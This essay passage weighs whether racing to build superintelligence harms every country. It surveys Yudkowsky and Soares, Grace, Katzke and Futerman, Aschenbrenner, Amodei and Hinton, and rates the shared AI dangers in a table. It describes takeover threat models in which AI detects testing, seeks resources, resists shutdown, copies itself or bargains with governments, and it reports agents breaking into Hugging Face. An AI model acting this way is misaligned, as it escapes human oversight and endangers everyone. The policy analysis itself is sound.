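
If all four premises are true, anyone who builds a superintelligence before somebody solves alignment will probably ruin every country, including their own. The premise about borders supports the claim that the harm would reach every country, and the premise about resources describes how it could occur without anyone planning an attack. The claim that the danger is the same whoever builds the AI depends on the premise about flags and motives, which is plausible only while alignment remains unsolved.

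**Alignment is unsolved.** Rewards are an unreliable way to give a system a goal, and developers may also describe the goal badly, like the sorcerer's apprentice whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods. Testing offers limited reassurance because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, leading AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour. The researchers also worry that a few years of well-behaved AI might make governments complacent, just as governments have grown complacent about nuclear deterrence because it has not failed so far.

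**A misaligned superintelligence would seek resources and resist correction.** Hinton explained to PBS that someone who wants to get to the airport adopts a smaller goal, such as finding a taxi. An AI system that can set smaller goals for itself would soon find that having more control helps with almost any task. Staying switched on helps too, since a system cannot finish its work after someone turns it off. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence could spread copies of itself through the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. It would not have to be conscious to do any of this.

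This premise describes a tendency, and it may be wrong. Some philosophers have suggested that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is morally right and act on it. Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers dispute whether intelligent minds would agree about morality, and that a system might know what was right without doing it. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

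**No border or alliance would contain it.** Software can cross a border without an army, and rivalry between countries might help it spread. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion by Lukas Gloor that a superintelligence could send its own code to foreign governments, with engineering instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world. A government with little to lose might accept. On this account, a hostile country could give the system somewhere to go, because it would not want to help its rival switch the system off. Konopinski and his colleagues calculated whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but nobody has made a similar calculation for this danger, so the premise rests mainly on reasoning about what a very capable system could do.

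**None of this depends on the builder's nationality or motives.** Senator Ted Cruz told reporters in September 2026 that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather have American ones than Chinese ones. Someone who accepts the first three premises would answer that it would not matter who had built the robots if no one could control them. But for the risk to be the same whoever builds the AI, every builder must also be equally likely to lose control of it. One could defend that claim by arguing either that controlling the AI is so hard that no amount of care available today would help, or that a race would make every builder careless.

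Rendall and colleagues make the second argument, that a race would leave less time for alignment research, divert money from it and encourage programmers to loosen restraints. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. When any one of many groups can act alone, the least cautious may decide the outcome for all, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. That is a good reason to avoid a race, but it also implies that some builders are more dangerous than others. Rendall and colleagues do not need to show that AI is equally dangerous whoever builds it, and they do not quite claim that it is.

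### Near-certain ruin

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assert that every country loses, whoever builds superhuman AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that losing control is the default outcome of building such AI. The Decoder quotes the book's central prediction that everyone on Earth will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. The prediction makes no exception for a well-meaning company or a democratic government.

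*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website If Anyone Builds It, argues that a country that understood the danger would have no incentive to rush ahead. It would want a treaty and would help to enforce it, out of fear for its own people. The article gives the example of North Korea, which it says broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has not used them because its leaders understand that nobody wins a nuclear holocaust.

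The example shows that even reckless governments avoid an act they expect to destroy them. But North Korea's leaders know that other nuclear powers could retaliate, and they have seen what nuclear weapons do, whereas no government has seen a superintelligence escape. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that everything depends on whether leaders come to believe in the danger, but they think the reasoning is simple enough to follow.

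They do not rely on everyone believing that every country would lose. If one government still wanted to build a superintelligence, they propose that the major powers warn that government that they would treat the attempt as a threat to their own survival. The treaty would need monitoring and, as a last resort, military force. As a precedent, they cite the limited American strike of June 2025 on Iran's nuclear programme. Unlike Iran, however, the countries closest to building a superintelligence have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless. They think either might take the risk, though, if it saw the other about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

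### Why winning might not help the winner

Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI experts, makes an argument that requires less certainty than this. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, an article for TIME in May 2023, she points out that one side can win a traditional arms race, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one person considers sprinting because he thinks someone else might, and he trusts himself to sprint more carefully.

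Whether sprinting is a mistake depends on the ice. Grace lists what a government or company would have to know:

- how much safety it would gain by going slower
- how far its own spending on safety would protect everyone else
- whether coming second would be a small loss or a disaster
- how much the danger would rise if others sped up
- how others would respond

She objects to calling AI an arms race before anyone has worked out the answers, especially since researchers and investors may gain from a race that is bad for everyone else. She does not claim that the answers always favour caution.

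In her more recent version, *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines several cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The cities are racing, but that does not show that winning would be good for them.

The two analogies have different implications for a country's rivals. If one person sprinting on thin ice can drown the whole crowd, everyone has a reason to stop him. But if the soldiers in the Trojan horse would sack only the city that let them in, that city's enemies have no reason to warn it. The Trojan horse is enough to show that a country might harm itself by racing. To show that countries should want to restrain one another, Grace needs the thin ice analogy or some other reason to think the harm would spread.

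In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2024) adopt two assumptions that the case for racing depends on and ask what else follows from them. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is. The first assumption is that whichever state builds a superintelligence first would gain a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

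They argue that one state could gain such an advantage only if AI improved very suddenly and could defeat other states' nuclear deterrents. If it improved slowly, rivals could catch up or intervene before the lead became decisive. But a sudden leap would also leave engineers little time to find new methods of control when the old ones stopped working, and a system strong enough to overpower every great power could also overpower the country that built it. The assumptions that make the advantage worth seeking therefore also make a loss of control more likely and more harmful.

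They also make war more likely. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might attack its rival's data centres and chip factories while it still could. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the leading state might avoid this:

- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do. In that case they would not be racing, and the leading state would lose its reason to race.
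- It might keep the project secret. But rivals could watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers, and spies might steal the results.
- Its rivals might hold back because they expected to win. That would require a very close race, with no lead to spend on safety.

Even a state that avoided war and kept control of its superintelligence would face a danger at home. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over the rest of the country, which would make a coup much easier. The United States might lose its own democracy this way, even if its government had joined the race to protect democracy from China.

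Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Their argument works best against people who want a superintelligence for military dominance. It barely applies to a government that wants better AI for its economy or wants to keep a general technological lead, and they say that such a lead need not involve a race to superintelligence.

### Helping a rival to keep control

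Rendall and colleagues apply similar reasoning to American policy. They warn that a race could lead to a loss of control, that the United States might not win it, and that it could help start a war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence yet, and warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

Rendall and colleagues see difficulties in most proposals for stopping a race. A ban or moratorium would require inspections, and governments might not allow enough of them. Even a successful agreement might not last, because better algorithms would eventually let people build a superintelligence on ordinary hardware. An international agency, or a single international project with a monopoly on advanced research, would face some of the obstacles that have long hindered international control of atomic energy.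 Some writers would rather steer research towards technologies that favour defenders, but Rendall and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether or how that would work for superintelligence.

They have more hope for shared research on safety, because it could succeed even if everything else failed. They would begin by bringing more Chinese experts into existing international forums. The United States could also act alone, by publishing whatever it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Similarly, no country would benefit if a rival lost control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to help the others keep control of theirs. Sharing safety research would also signal that a country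 did not want a race.

This advice follows from how widely the harm would spread. In an ordinary arms race, a government is pleased when its rival's weapon doesn't work. If a failure would harm everyone, it should want the rival's weapon to be safe. But a method that keeps a superintelligence under human control would also make it more obedient to whichever government owned it. A country that shared the method would face less danger from a rival's accident and possibly more from a rival's deliberate use of the AI. Sharing is worthwhile if the country fears the accident more.

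### If alignment turns out to be easy

A critic might object that if alignment were easy, a superintelligence would do what its builder wanted, so it would matter a great deal who built it. The claim that every country loses would then be false, and a country that had held back because of it might find itself at the mercy of one that had not.

People who hold the view can accept this, because their conclusion is conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their prediction to superintelligence built with techniques and understanding like today's. If someone solved alignment, the prediction would no longer apply. How much of the argument still held would depend on the solution. If any competent builder could use it, accidents would become rare, and the remaining danger would come from governments that deliberately used AI as a weapon. If it worked only for builders who took great care, a failure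 could still ruin every country, but its likelihood would depend on who built the AI.

If alignment were easy, more of Katzke and Futerman's argument would still hold than of Yudkowsky and Soares's, because a race could still provoke a war or concentrate power. The same is true of Rendall and colleagues' argument. Those dangers are reasons to fear a race between governments, but they do not show that the AI itself would threaten its builder.

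Supporters of the view disagree widely about the odds of catastrophe. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) cites Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that advanced AI could end humanity within thirty years. The Standard's *Guardrails for the machine age* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. In 2022, Grace surveyed more than 550 AI researchers, and nearly half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that the effects of high-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad.

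Hinton's and Hubinger's estimates allow for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence within the period they cover, while Yudkowsky and Soares say what would happen if somebody did. For example, if Hinton thought there was an even chance of anyone building one within thirty years, and that the danger came only from superintelligence, his estimate would imply a 20 to 40 per cent chance of extinction once it existed, which is still far from certain.

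Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a government might be reckless enough to build advanced AI if it believed the AI had a 95 per cent chance of bringing its creator wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They think those odds are badly wrong. But their claim that no informed country would race depends on governments accepting an estimate close to theirs, and many people who worry about AI do not.

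Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government could accept that the danger is shared and still build a superintelligence. Suppose the United States thinks that if it builds one, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, with fatal results for everyone. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If American leaders consider those outcomes equally bad, they will build, because building carries a 10 per cent risk and waiting a 20 per cent risk. They would wait if they could bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent, which is why Katzke and Futerman put so much weight on verification. If the chance of losing control were 95 per cent, the United States would do better to wait unless it was almost certain that China would go ahead, and even then building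 would lower the risk by no more than five percentage points.

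## The view that it matters which country builds it first

In Katzke and Futerman's example, American leaders would build a superintelligence partly because China might build one first and keep control of it. Showing that every country loses when control fails does not address that possibility.

People who care which country builds it first give three main reasons. A superintelligence that stayed under control might let its owner dominate every other state. The owner's political system would then affect how everyone lived. And unlike a country in a close race, one with a comfortable lead can slow down and make its AI safe without being overtaken. Someone who worried only about loss of control could still accept this third reason.

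### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave all three reasons in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider the essay the clearest expression of the view they oppose, and note its reported influence on American policy. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion to produce vastly superhuman systems about a year after AGI. He expects these systems to speed up every field of science and technology, including weapons.

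Aschenbrenner's historical model is the Gulf War of 1991, as B5Y Podcast's *Discussing "Situational Awareness" by Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) explains. An American-led coalition with much better sensors, aircraft and guided weapons beat a large Iraqi army in a ground campaign of about 100 hours. If AI compressed decades of military research into a few years, a short lead in AI might be worth as much as the coalition's long technological lead over Iraq. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however, so Aschenbrenner also has to show that superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent. He thinks it probably could.

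He fears that if China came first, it could set up a permanent totalitarian regime that ruled the world. But he does not think an American superintelligence would be safe by default. Bmann Consulting's *Situational Awareness* reproduces the opening of his chapter on alignment, where he calls controlling AI much smarter than humans an unsolved problem and warns that failure "could easily be catastrophic". He thinks people can solve it, but not in a hurry. One reader's notes on the essay, also titled *Situational Awareness*, record his argument that safety requires a healthy lead. He wanted the United States to be far ahead partly so that it could give up some of that lead and still be ahead.

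### Amodei, Trump and the race in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls for both a slower pace and an American lead. He wants to slow down because AI has begun to speed up its own development, and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet. He thinks even "an extra year or two" spent on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

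His plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that its employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it.

Amodei also writes that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage in which he gives two reasons. He says Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. He also says that even if those projects avoided the risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

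According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Amodei wants the United States to refuse to sell China advanced AI chips, act against smuggling, and stop unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of someone else's model. He wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, sees a tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at once. The two aims are compatible if China slows down more than the United States does. Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, so a larger lead would allow more caution.

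Amodei accepts that a loss of control over AI could harm everyone, but denies that it is equally likely no matter who builds the AI. In a second essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it".

President Trump makes a simpler case for winning, that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he called efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Elliot Leavy agrees with Trump in UnHerd's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). But the slogan assumes that the winner will control its AI. It also seems hard to reconcile with Trump's trade policy, because he has been more willing than Amodei to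 sell China capable chips, such as Nvidia's H200.

### Could the leader dominate everyone else?

In the ChinaTalk interview *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei described where such power might come from. He asked listeners to imagine a country gaining ten million people, all as able as Nobel Prize winners in every field. They could speed up its science and economy, analyse its intelligence and control swarms of drones.

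Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this would let one country dominate the rest, because its rivals would have capable AI too. They imagine numbering AI systems by ability. A country with a system at level 30 might overpower one whose best system was at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. If progress comes in small steps, the leader has to get many steps ahead, and they give several reasons why that would be difficult:

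- Catching up may be easier than pushing ahead. Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, while a follower can learn from the leader's models.
- A rival could steal the leading model. On a five-level scale of security, where only the top level stops a determined and well-resourced state, AI companies are at about two or three.
- A rival that expected to lose could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.
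- Military strength may depend mostly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and AI may not speed up their manufacture much while robotics lags behind.

In *Why America Wins*, forecasters at AI Futures Project also expect leaks to keep the leading American and Chinese companies within a year or so of each other. They think that both countries will tighten security, but that a severe crackdown would slow a country's own research.

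Aschenbrenner would reply that an intelligence explosion could put the leader far ahead before anyone caught up or stole anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer, much as Katzke and Futerman do, that such rapid progress would make the AI harder to control, and that a government that had lost control of its AI would not be able to use it to dominate anyone. This weakens the case for racing, but it does not rule out that a fast-moving leader could be lucky enough to keep control.

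They put the argument into numbers, in which a higher score is better for the country and only the order matters:

| What the two countries do | Scores if winning brings domination | Scores after their revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

The original scores form a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the score for a joint race, because such a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They also lower the score for racing alone, because it is doubtful that this would lead to domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

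That is true only in the strict sense. With the revised scores, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races. A government with any doubt about its rival would therefore race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum need their further arguments that racing provokes the rival and that cooperation has benefits of its own. If those benefits raised the score for joint restraint from 3 to 3.5, for example, the game would become a stag hunt, and a country should hold back if it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to do so. Their scores also leave out the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than a rival's domination, and including it would strengthen their case.

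Nuclear weapons are the most obvious obstacle to domination, because a country that could still destroy the leading country's cities would not have to obey it. James Fearon argued in a 2025 essay for RAND that countermeasures could preserve that ability even against an attacker with superintelligence.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers and an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. The attacker then has only about a 36 per cent chance of destroying them all. It would be risking its own cities on a plan it could never fully rehearse, and the defender could improve its odds by adding launchers or decoys.

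The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that launchers fail independently. If AI let the attacker cut the defender's communications, every launcher might fail together, because nobody could pass on the order to fire. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take such threats to nuclear forces seriously and use them as a reason not to race. They can still doubt that a lead would bring domination, even though a lead would be worth more if it could disarm a nuclear rival. A government might start a war merely because it feared that its deterrent was vulnerable, but a rival could dominate it only if the deterrent really was vulnerable.

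Even a monopoly on a powerful weapon may not let a country dominate its rivals. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet it could not make the Soviet Union leave eastern Europe.

People can favor an American lead without claiming that the winner would rule the world. In *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, Anthropic expects a continuing contest and objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. Its example is its own model Claude Mythos Preview, which can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure.

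Such a lead could do serious harm even if it lasted only a few months. That is a good reason to care who comes first, but a much weaker reason to risk human extinction, because the country that came second could recover. How much the lead mattered would also depend on the ability in question. Bauschard points out that a country with a better model would still need factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers to produce drones.

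### The owner's political system

If one country did gain a decisive advantage, everyone else would have to live with its government's choices. Anthropic worries about an authoritarian government in that position because dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish the rest of the population, and powerful AI might do that work instead. Anthropic also says that Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and other surveillance in Xinjiang, and that China exports such technology to other autocrats.

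Someone can accept that a loss of control would ruin every country and still find this argument convincing. Suppose any country that built a superintelligence would have a 30 per cent chance of losing control, with equally terrible results for everyone. In the other 70 per cent of cases, the country would stay in control, and it would matter which country it was.

But preferring an American winner is not enough to justify racing. Suppose the United States and China are equally likely to win, and racing would raise the chance of losing control of the AI, and so of extinction, from 30 to 40 per cent. If a person values extinction at 0, a Chinese victory at 50 and an American victory at 100, racing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance that the United States comes first from 50 to more than 75 per cent. If she thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction, an increase to about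 58 per cent is enough. If she values a Chinese victory at 90, even certainty that the United States would come first would not justify the extra risk.

A lot therefore depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be. Bauschard argues that Amodei moves too quickly from China being authoritarian to China endangering the world. A government that is harsh at home can be cautious abroad, and democracies can start wars. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, though Taiwan has good reason not to be reassured by that.

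A defender of the American lead could answer that China's past restraint shows only how it behaves when other countries can resist, and that a decisive advantage would end that resistance. This is a fair point, but it applies to the United States as well. Either government would then face only the limits set by its own institutions. American leaders face elections, independent courts and a free press, while Chinese leaders face much weaker checks. But foreigners who would depend on American elections for protection cannot vote in them.

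Those institutions might not survive a superintelligence either. Soldiers and officials can refuse an illegal order, which helps protect a democracy from its own leaders. If AI can replace a dictator's police, it can also replace the people who might stop a president or a company from seizing power. Katzke and Futerman's warning about a coup applies here. Kumari reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, named loss of control and too much power in the hands of one person or company as two major risks.

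Aschenbrenner proposes a government project with a sound chain of command, backed by a coalition of democracies. The outside evaluators Amodei proposes would make it harder for a company to hide what it was doing, though he wants them to check safety rather than guard against coups. Brivael Le Pogam, an AI entrepreneur quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), complains that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would regulate it. The case for a democratic owner depends on the owner staying democratic, and these proposals do not yet explain how to ensure that.

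### Whether a lead buys safety

Suppose a country is twelve months ahead and needs nine months to make its AI safe. It can spend the nine months and still finish first. If it is only two months ahead, it has to choose between finishing first and finishing safely. Anthropic adds that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to impose regulation. The company hopes that tighter export controls and action against distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months.

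This argument should appeal to anyone who fears a loss of control, provided the leader is at least as careful as its rival. But the present lead looks too short. Amodei wants an extra year or two, and according to Freedom Bunker's report on his second essay, American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States used its whole lead to slow down, it would gain a year at most. The lead Anthropic hopes for would be long enough, but the delay might use up all of it. For a longer delay, the United States would need China to slow down too.

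The companies behind a country's lead also compete with each other. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four new models since mid-October. A company that slows down alone may fall behind its American competitors, so Amodei wants companies in democracies to slow down together. The New Indian Express says this would require an exemption from competition law.

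Until that happens, Anthropic hopes that competing at the frontier will encourage other companies to copy its safety practices. The blogger thezvi replies that it also encourages them to race. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate".

How a country gets its lead also matters. If the United States moves a year ahead by working faster and then spends the year on safety, superintelligence arrives no later than it would have anyway. Slowing China down gives the United States more time without bringing the danger forward. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe another problem with speed. If development goes twice as fast, each generation of AI is in use for half as long before a more capable one replaces it, so researchers have less time to learn from it and use it for safety work.

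Supporters of faster development reply that alignment researchers need powerful models to study. Amodei agrees that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense for this reason, because studying the alignment of the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he describes today's models as an almost endless source of insight, so the need for more powerful models to study now gives him less reason to hurry.

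Export controls avoid the problem of speeding up, but they make an agreement with China harder to reach. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, calls it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. The American legal scholar Salib (2026) sees the same difficulty. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to obtain a mutual deal. On this view, the ability to hold China back is more useful for bargaining than as a permanent policy.

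Even a country that uses its lead to make its AI safe may not be protected for long. Suppose the United States takes an extra year and builds a superintelligence that stays under control. If China later builds one without solving the same problems and loses control of it, Americans may still suffer. To prevent that, the United States could share what it had learned about alignment, as Rendall and colleagues recommend, or use its own superintelligence to stop or contain the Chinese one. Stopping China by force would require something close to a decisive strategic advantage. Fearon, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, finds that the most doubtful part of the case for winning.

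## The view that some AI dangers are shared and others are not

People who expect every country to lose from advanced AI and people who want their own country to build it first often have different dangers in mind. A superintelligence that escaped human control might be disastrous for every country, while a swarm of military drones harms whoever it attacks. Because the term "AI risk" covers both, some researchers think that whether countries share the risk depends on which danger is meant.

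Geoffrey Hinton is among those who think countries share some AI dangers but not others. In a conversation transcribed in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), he said governments will cooperate to prevent an AI takeover and to stop AI from making it easy to create new viruses, because no government wants either. He said their interests are opposed over cyberattacks, fake videos and lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, and that "there's no way they're going to cooperate" on those.

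Hinton had made much the same distinction in July 2025 on One Decision's podcast *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025). He said every country could help to prevent an AI takeover, just as the United States and the Soviet Union had worked together to prevent a nuclear war, but nothing would stop the big arms suppliers from developing autonomous weapons. Days later, Jin and Qian (2025) reported from Shanghai in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* that he expected any country that found a way to prevent a takeover would gladly share it.

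About ten years before the podcast, Hinton and others wrote to Britain's defence ministry to ask for regulation of autonomous weapons. As he remembers it, the ministry replied that such weapons were too far off to worry about, and then that they could be very useful. Web Summit's *Governments should force AI firms to run ‘lots of safety experiments’* quotes his complaint that AI regulations always exempt military uses. The European Union's AI Act does exempt them.

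He thinks governments might change their minds once they have seen autonomous weapons in use, as they did about poison gas after the First World War. He told the podcast that nobody was using chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the United States accused Russia in 2024 of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops. Still, gas has played a far smaller part in that war than it did in the First World War.

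His claim about viruses also needs qualifying. The Soviet germ weapons programme showed that governments can agree nobody else should have a technology and still be unwilling to give it up themselves.

### Who would suffer and who might gain

Loss of control is the danger with the least obvious winner, since the country that built the AI would be among the first to face it. It could also lead to other dangers. 24 Chasa reports Hinton's warning that a superintelligence might create viruses like the one that causes Covid, or get into the systems that control nuclear weapons. Countries could then suffer a pandemic or a nuclear strike that no government had chosen.

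In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, Hinton expects that AI will soon make it relatively easy to design something like Covid, so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos". He objects to companies publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone can then retrain the model to help with an attack. An attacker can pick whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so one careless company can undo the precautions of all the others. Every country therefore has a reason to care how foreign companies behave. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton also suggests a precaution that does not depend on AI companies. He wants firms that make genetic sequences to order to check that they are not making something dangerous.

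Governments have conflicting interests over cyberattacks by states, because a state that breaks into a rival's ministries or power grid gains information or a means of sabotage to use in a war. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, the United States and China were taking tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at the most capable AI models by July 2026. But an attacker cannot always control where the damage spreads. In 2017, Russian military hackers hid destructive software, known as NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The software spread around the world within hours, paralysed the Danish shipping company Maersk and reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. A former White House official put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

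Governments' interests overlap more when the attackers are criminals. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), an essay by the Swiss diplomat Thomas Greminger, cites the recent UN Convention against Cybercrime as evidence that rivals can still reach agreements. But some governments have less to fear from criminals than others. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and many ransomware programs skip computers set to Russian. The gangs apparently hope that the Russian police will leave them alone in return, and a government has little reason to pursue criminals who rob only foreigners.

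A large enough cyberattack could become a shared danger. According to 444.hu's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót az AI alapjainak Nobel-díjas* (2026), Hinton thinks that by the end of 2027 an AI attack might black out much of the world or bring down the global payments system for a week. He expects people would recover and the shock would bring most world leaders to their senses. Few governments could hope to gain from such an attack, although he lists cyberattacks among the issues on which their interests conflict. AI agents can also break into computers without orders, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in 2026, which is closer to a small loss of control than to an attack by a state.

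Military advantage is the least shared of these dangers because it helps one country at another's expense. Hinton's greatest worry about autonomous weapons is that they would make it easier for powerful countries to invade small, poor ones. Voters object when their own young soldiers die, and a country that sends machines loses fewer of them. But some military accidents would hurt both sides. A faulty automated warning could start a nuclear war, which helps explain why Washington and Beijing could agree in 2024, as The Korea Times notes, not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI.

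Economic disruption would reach almost everywhere, and some people would profit from it. Hinton told One Decision that his niece, who answers letters for a health service, used to spend 25 minutes on each letter. With an AI draft she spends five, so a fifth of the staff could answer the same number of letters. Whether anyone loses a job depends on how much demand for the work grows. Hinton thinks patients could easily use five times as much medical care, but he does not expect demand for most other services to grow that much.

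Jobs may also be lost in one country while the profits go to another. Call centres and similar businesses employ well over a million people in the Philippines. If their American customers switched to American AI, those wages would stop, and some of the money would go to companies that the Philippine government could not easily tax to support the unemployed. According to the Korea Times, the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China has 15 per cent and the European Union has about 5 per cent. Most countries therefore have very little of the equipment that would earn the profits.

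Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people might also lose influence gradually, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers. If AI could fill those roles, institutions would have less reason to listen to them. A country that insisted on keeping people in charge might fall behind one that did not.

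Rulers, however, might welcome some of these dangers. Hinton told Zhao that a government that controls AI can very easily suppress dissent, and he said this of both the United States and China. Ordinary people in every country could lose power while the officials who negotiate treaties gain it.

The table rates each danger on reach (whether it harms every state), builder-independence (whether it is equally likely whoever builds the AI) and intent-independence (whether it can happen without anyone deciding to attack).

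| Danger | Reach | Builder-independence | Intent-independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Disputed. An AI that could resist every government would threaten them all, but a smaller failure might stay local. | Disputed. The odds are equal only if no builder knows how to keep control, or if racing makes all of them equally careless. | Yes. The AI could resist people while pursuing some other goal. |
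| Engineered pandemic | Yes, if the virus spreads easily between people. | No. Weak safeguards at one company make an attack easier. | Mostly no. Someone has to make and release the virus, unless it leaks from a laboratory or an AI acts alone. |
| Cyberattack by a state | Usually no. The attacker picks a target, but the damage can spread. | No. A better model helps its owner to attack. | No. A government orders the attack, though it may not intend the spread. |
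| Cyberattack by criminals | Partly. Gangs can strike almost anywhere but spare some countries. | No. Criminals need a model that will help them, so safeguards matter. | No. The criminals choose to attack. |
| Military advantage | No. The owner gains what its rivals lose. | No. Who is in danger depends on who owns the weapons. | Mostly no. A government has to use the weapons or threaten to, accidents aside. |
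| Economic disruption | Partly. Workers almost everywhere could lose their jobs, but some countries might gain overall. | Mostly yes. Employers would replace workers whoever built the AI, though the builder's country would keep more of the profit. | Yes. Employers only have to want lower costs. |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Yes for ordinary people, though rulers might gain. | Mostly yes. Competition pushes every country the same way, but strong institutions might resist for longer. | Yes. It could result from many separate decisions to use AI. |

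Apart from loss of control, for which two ratings are disputed, the gradual loss of influence comes closest to passing all three tests. It may also be the danger governments are least eager to prevent.

### Why a worldwide danger can be uneven

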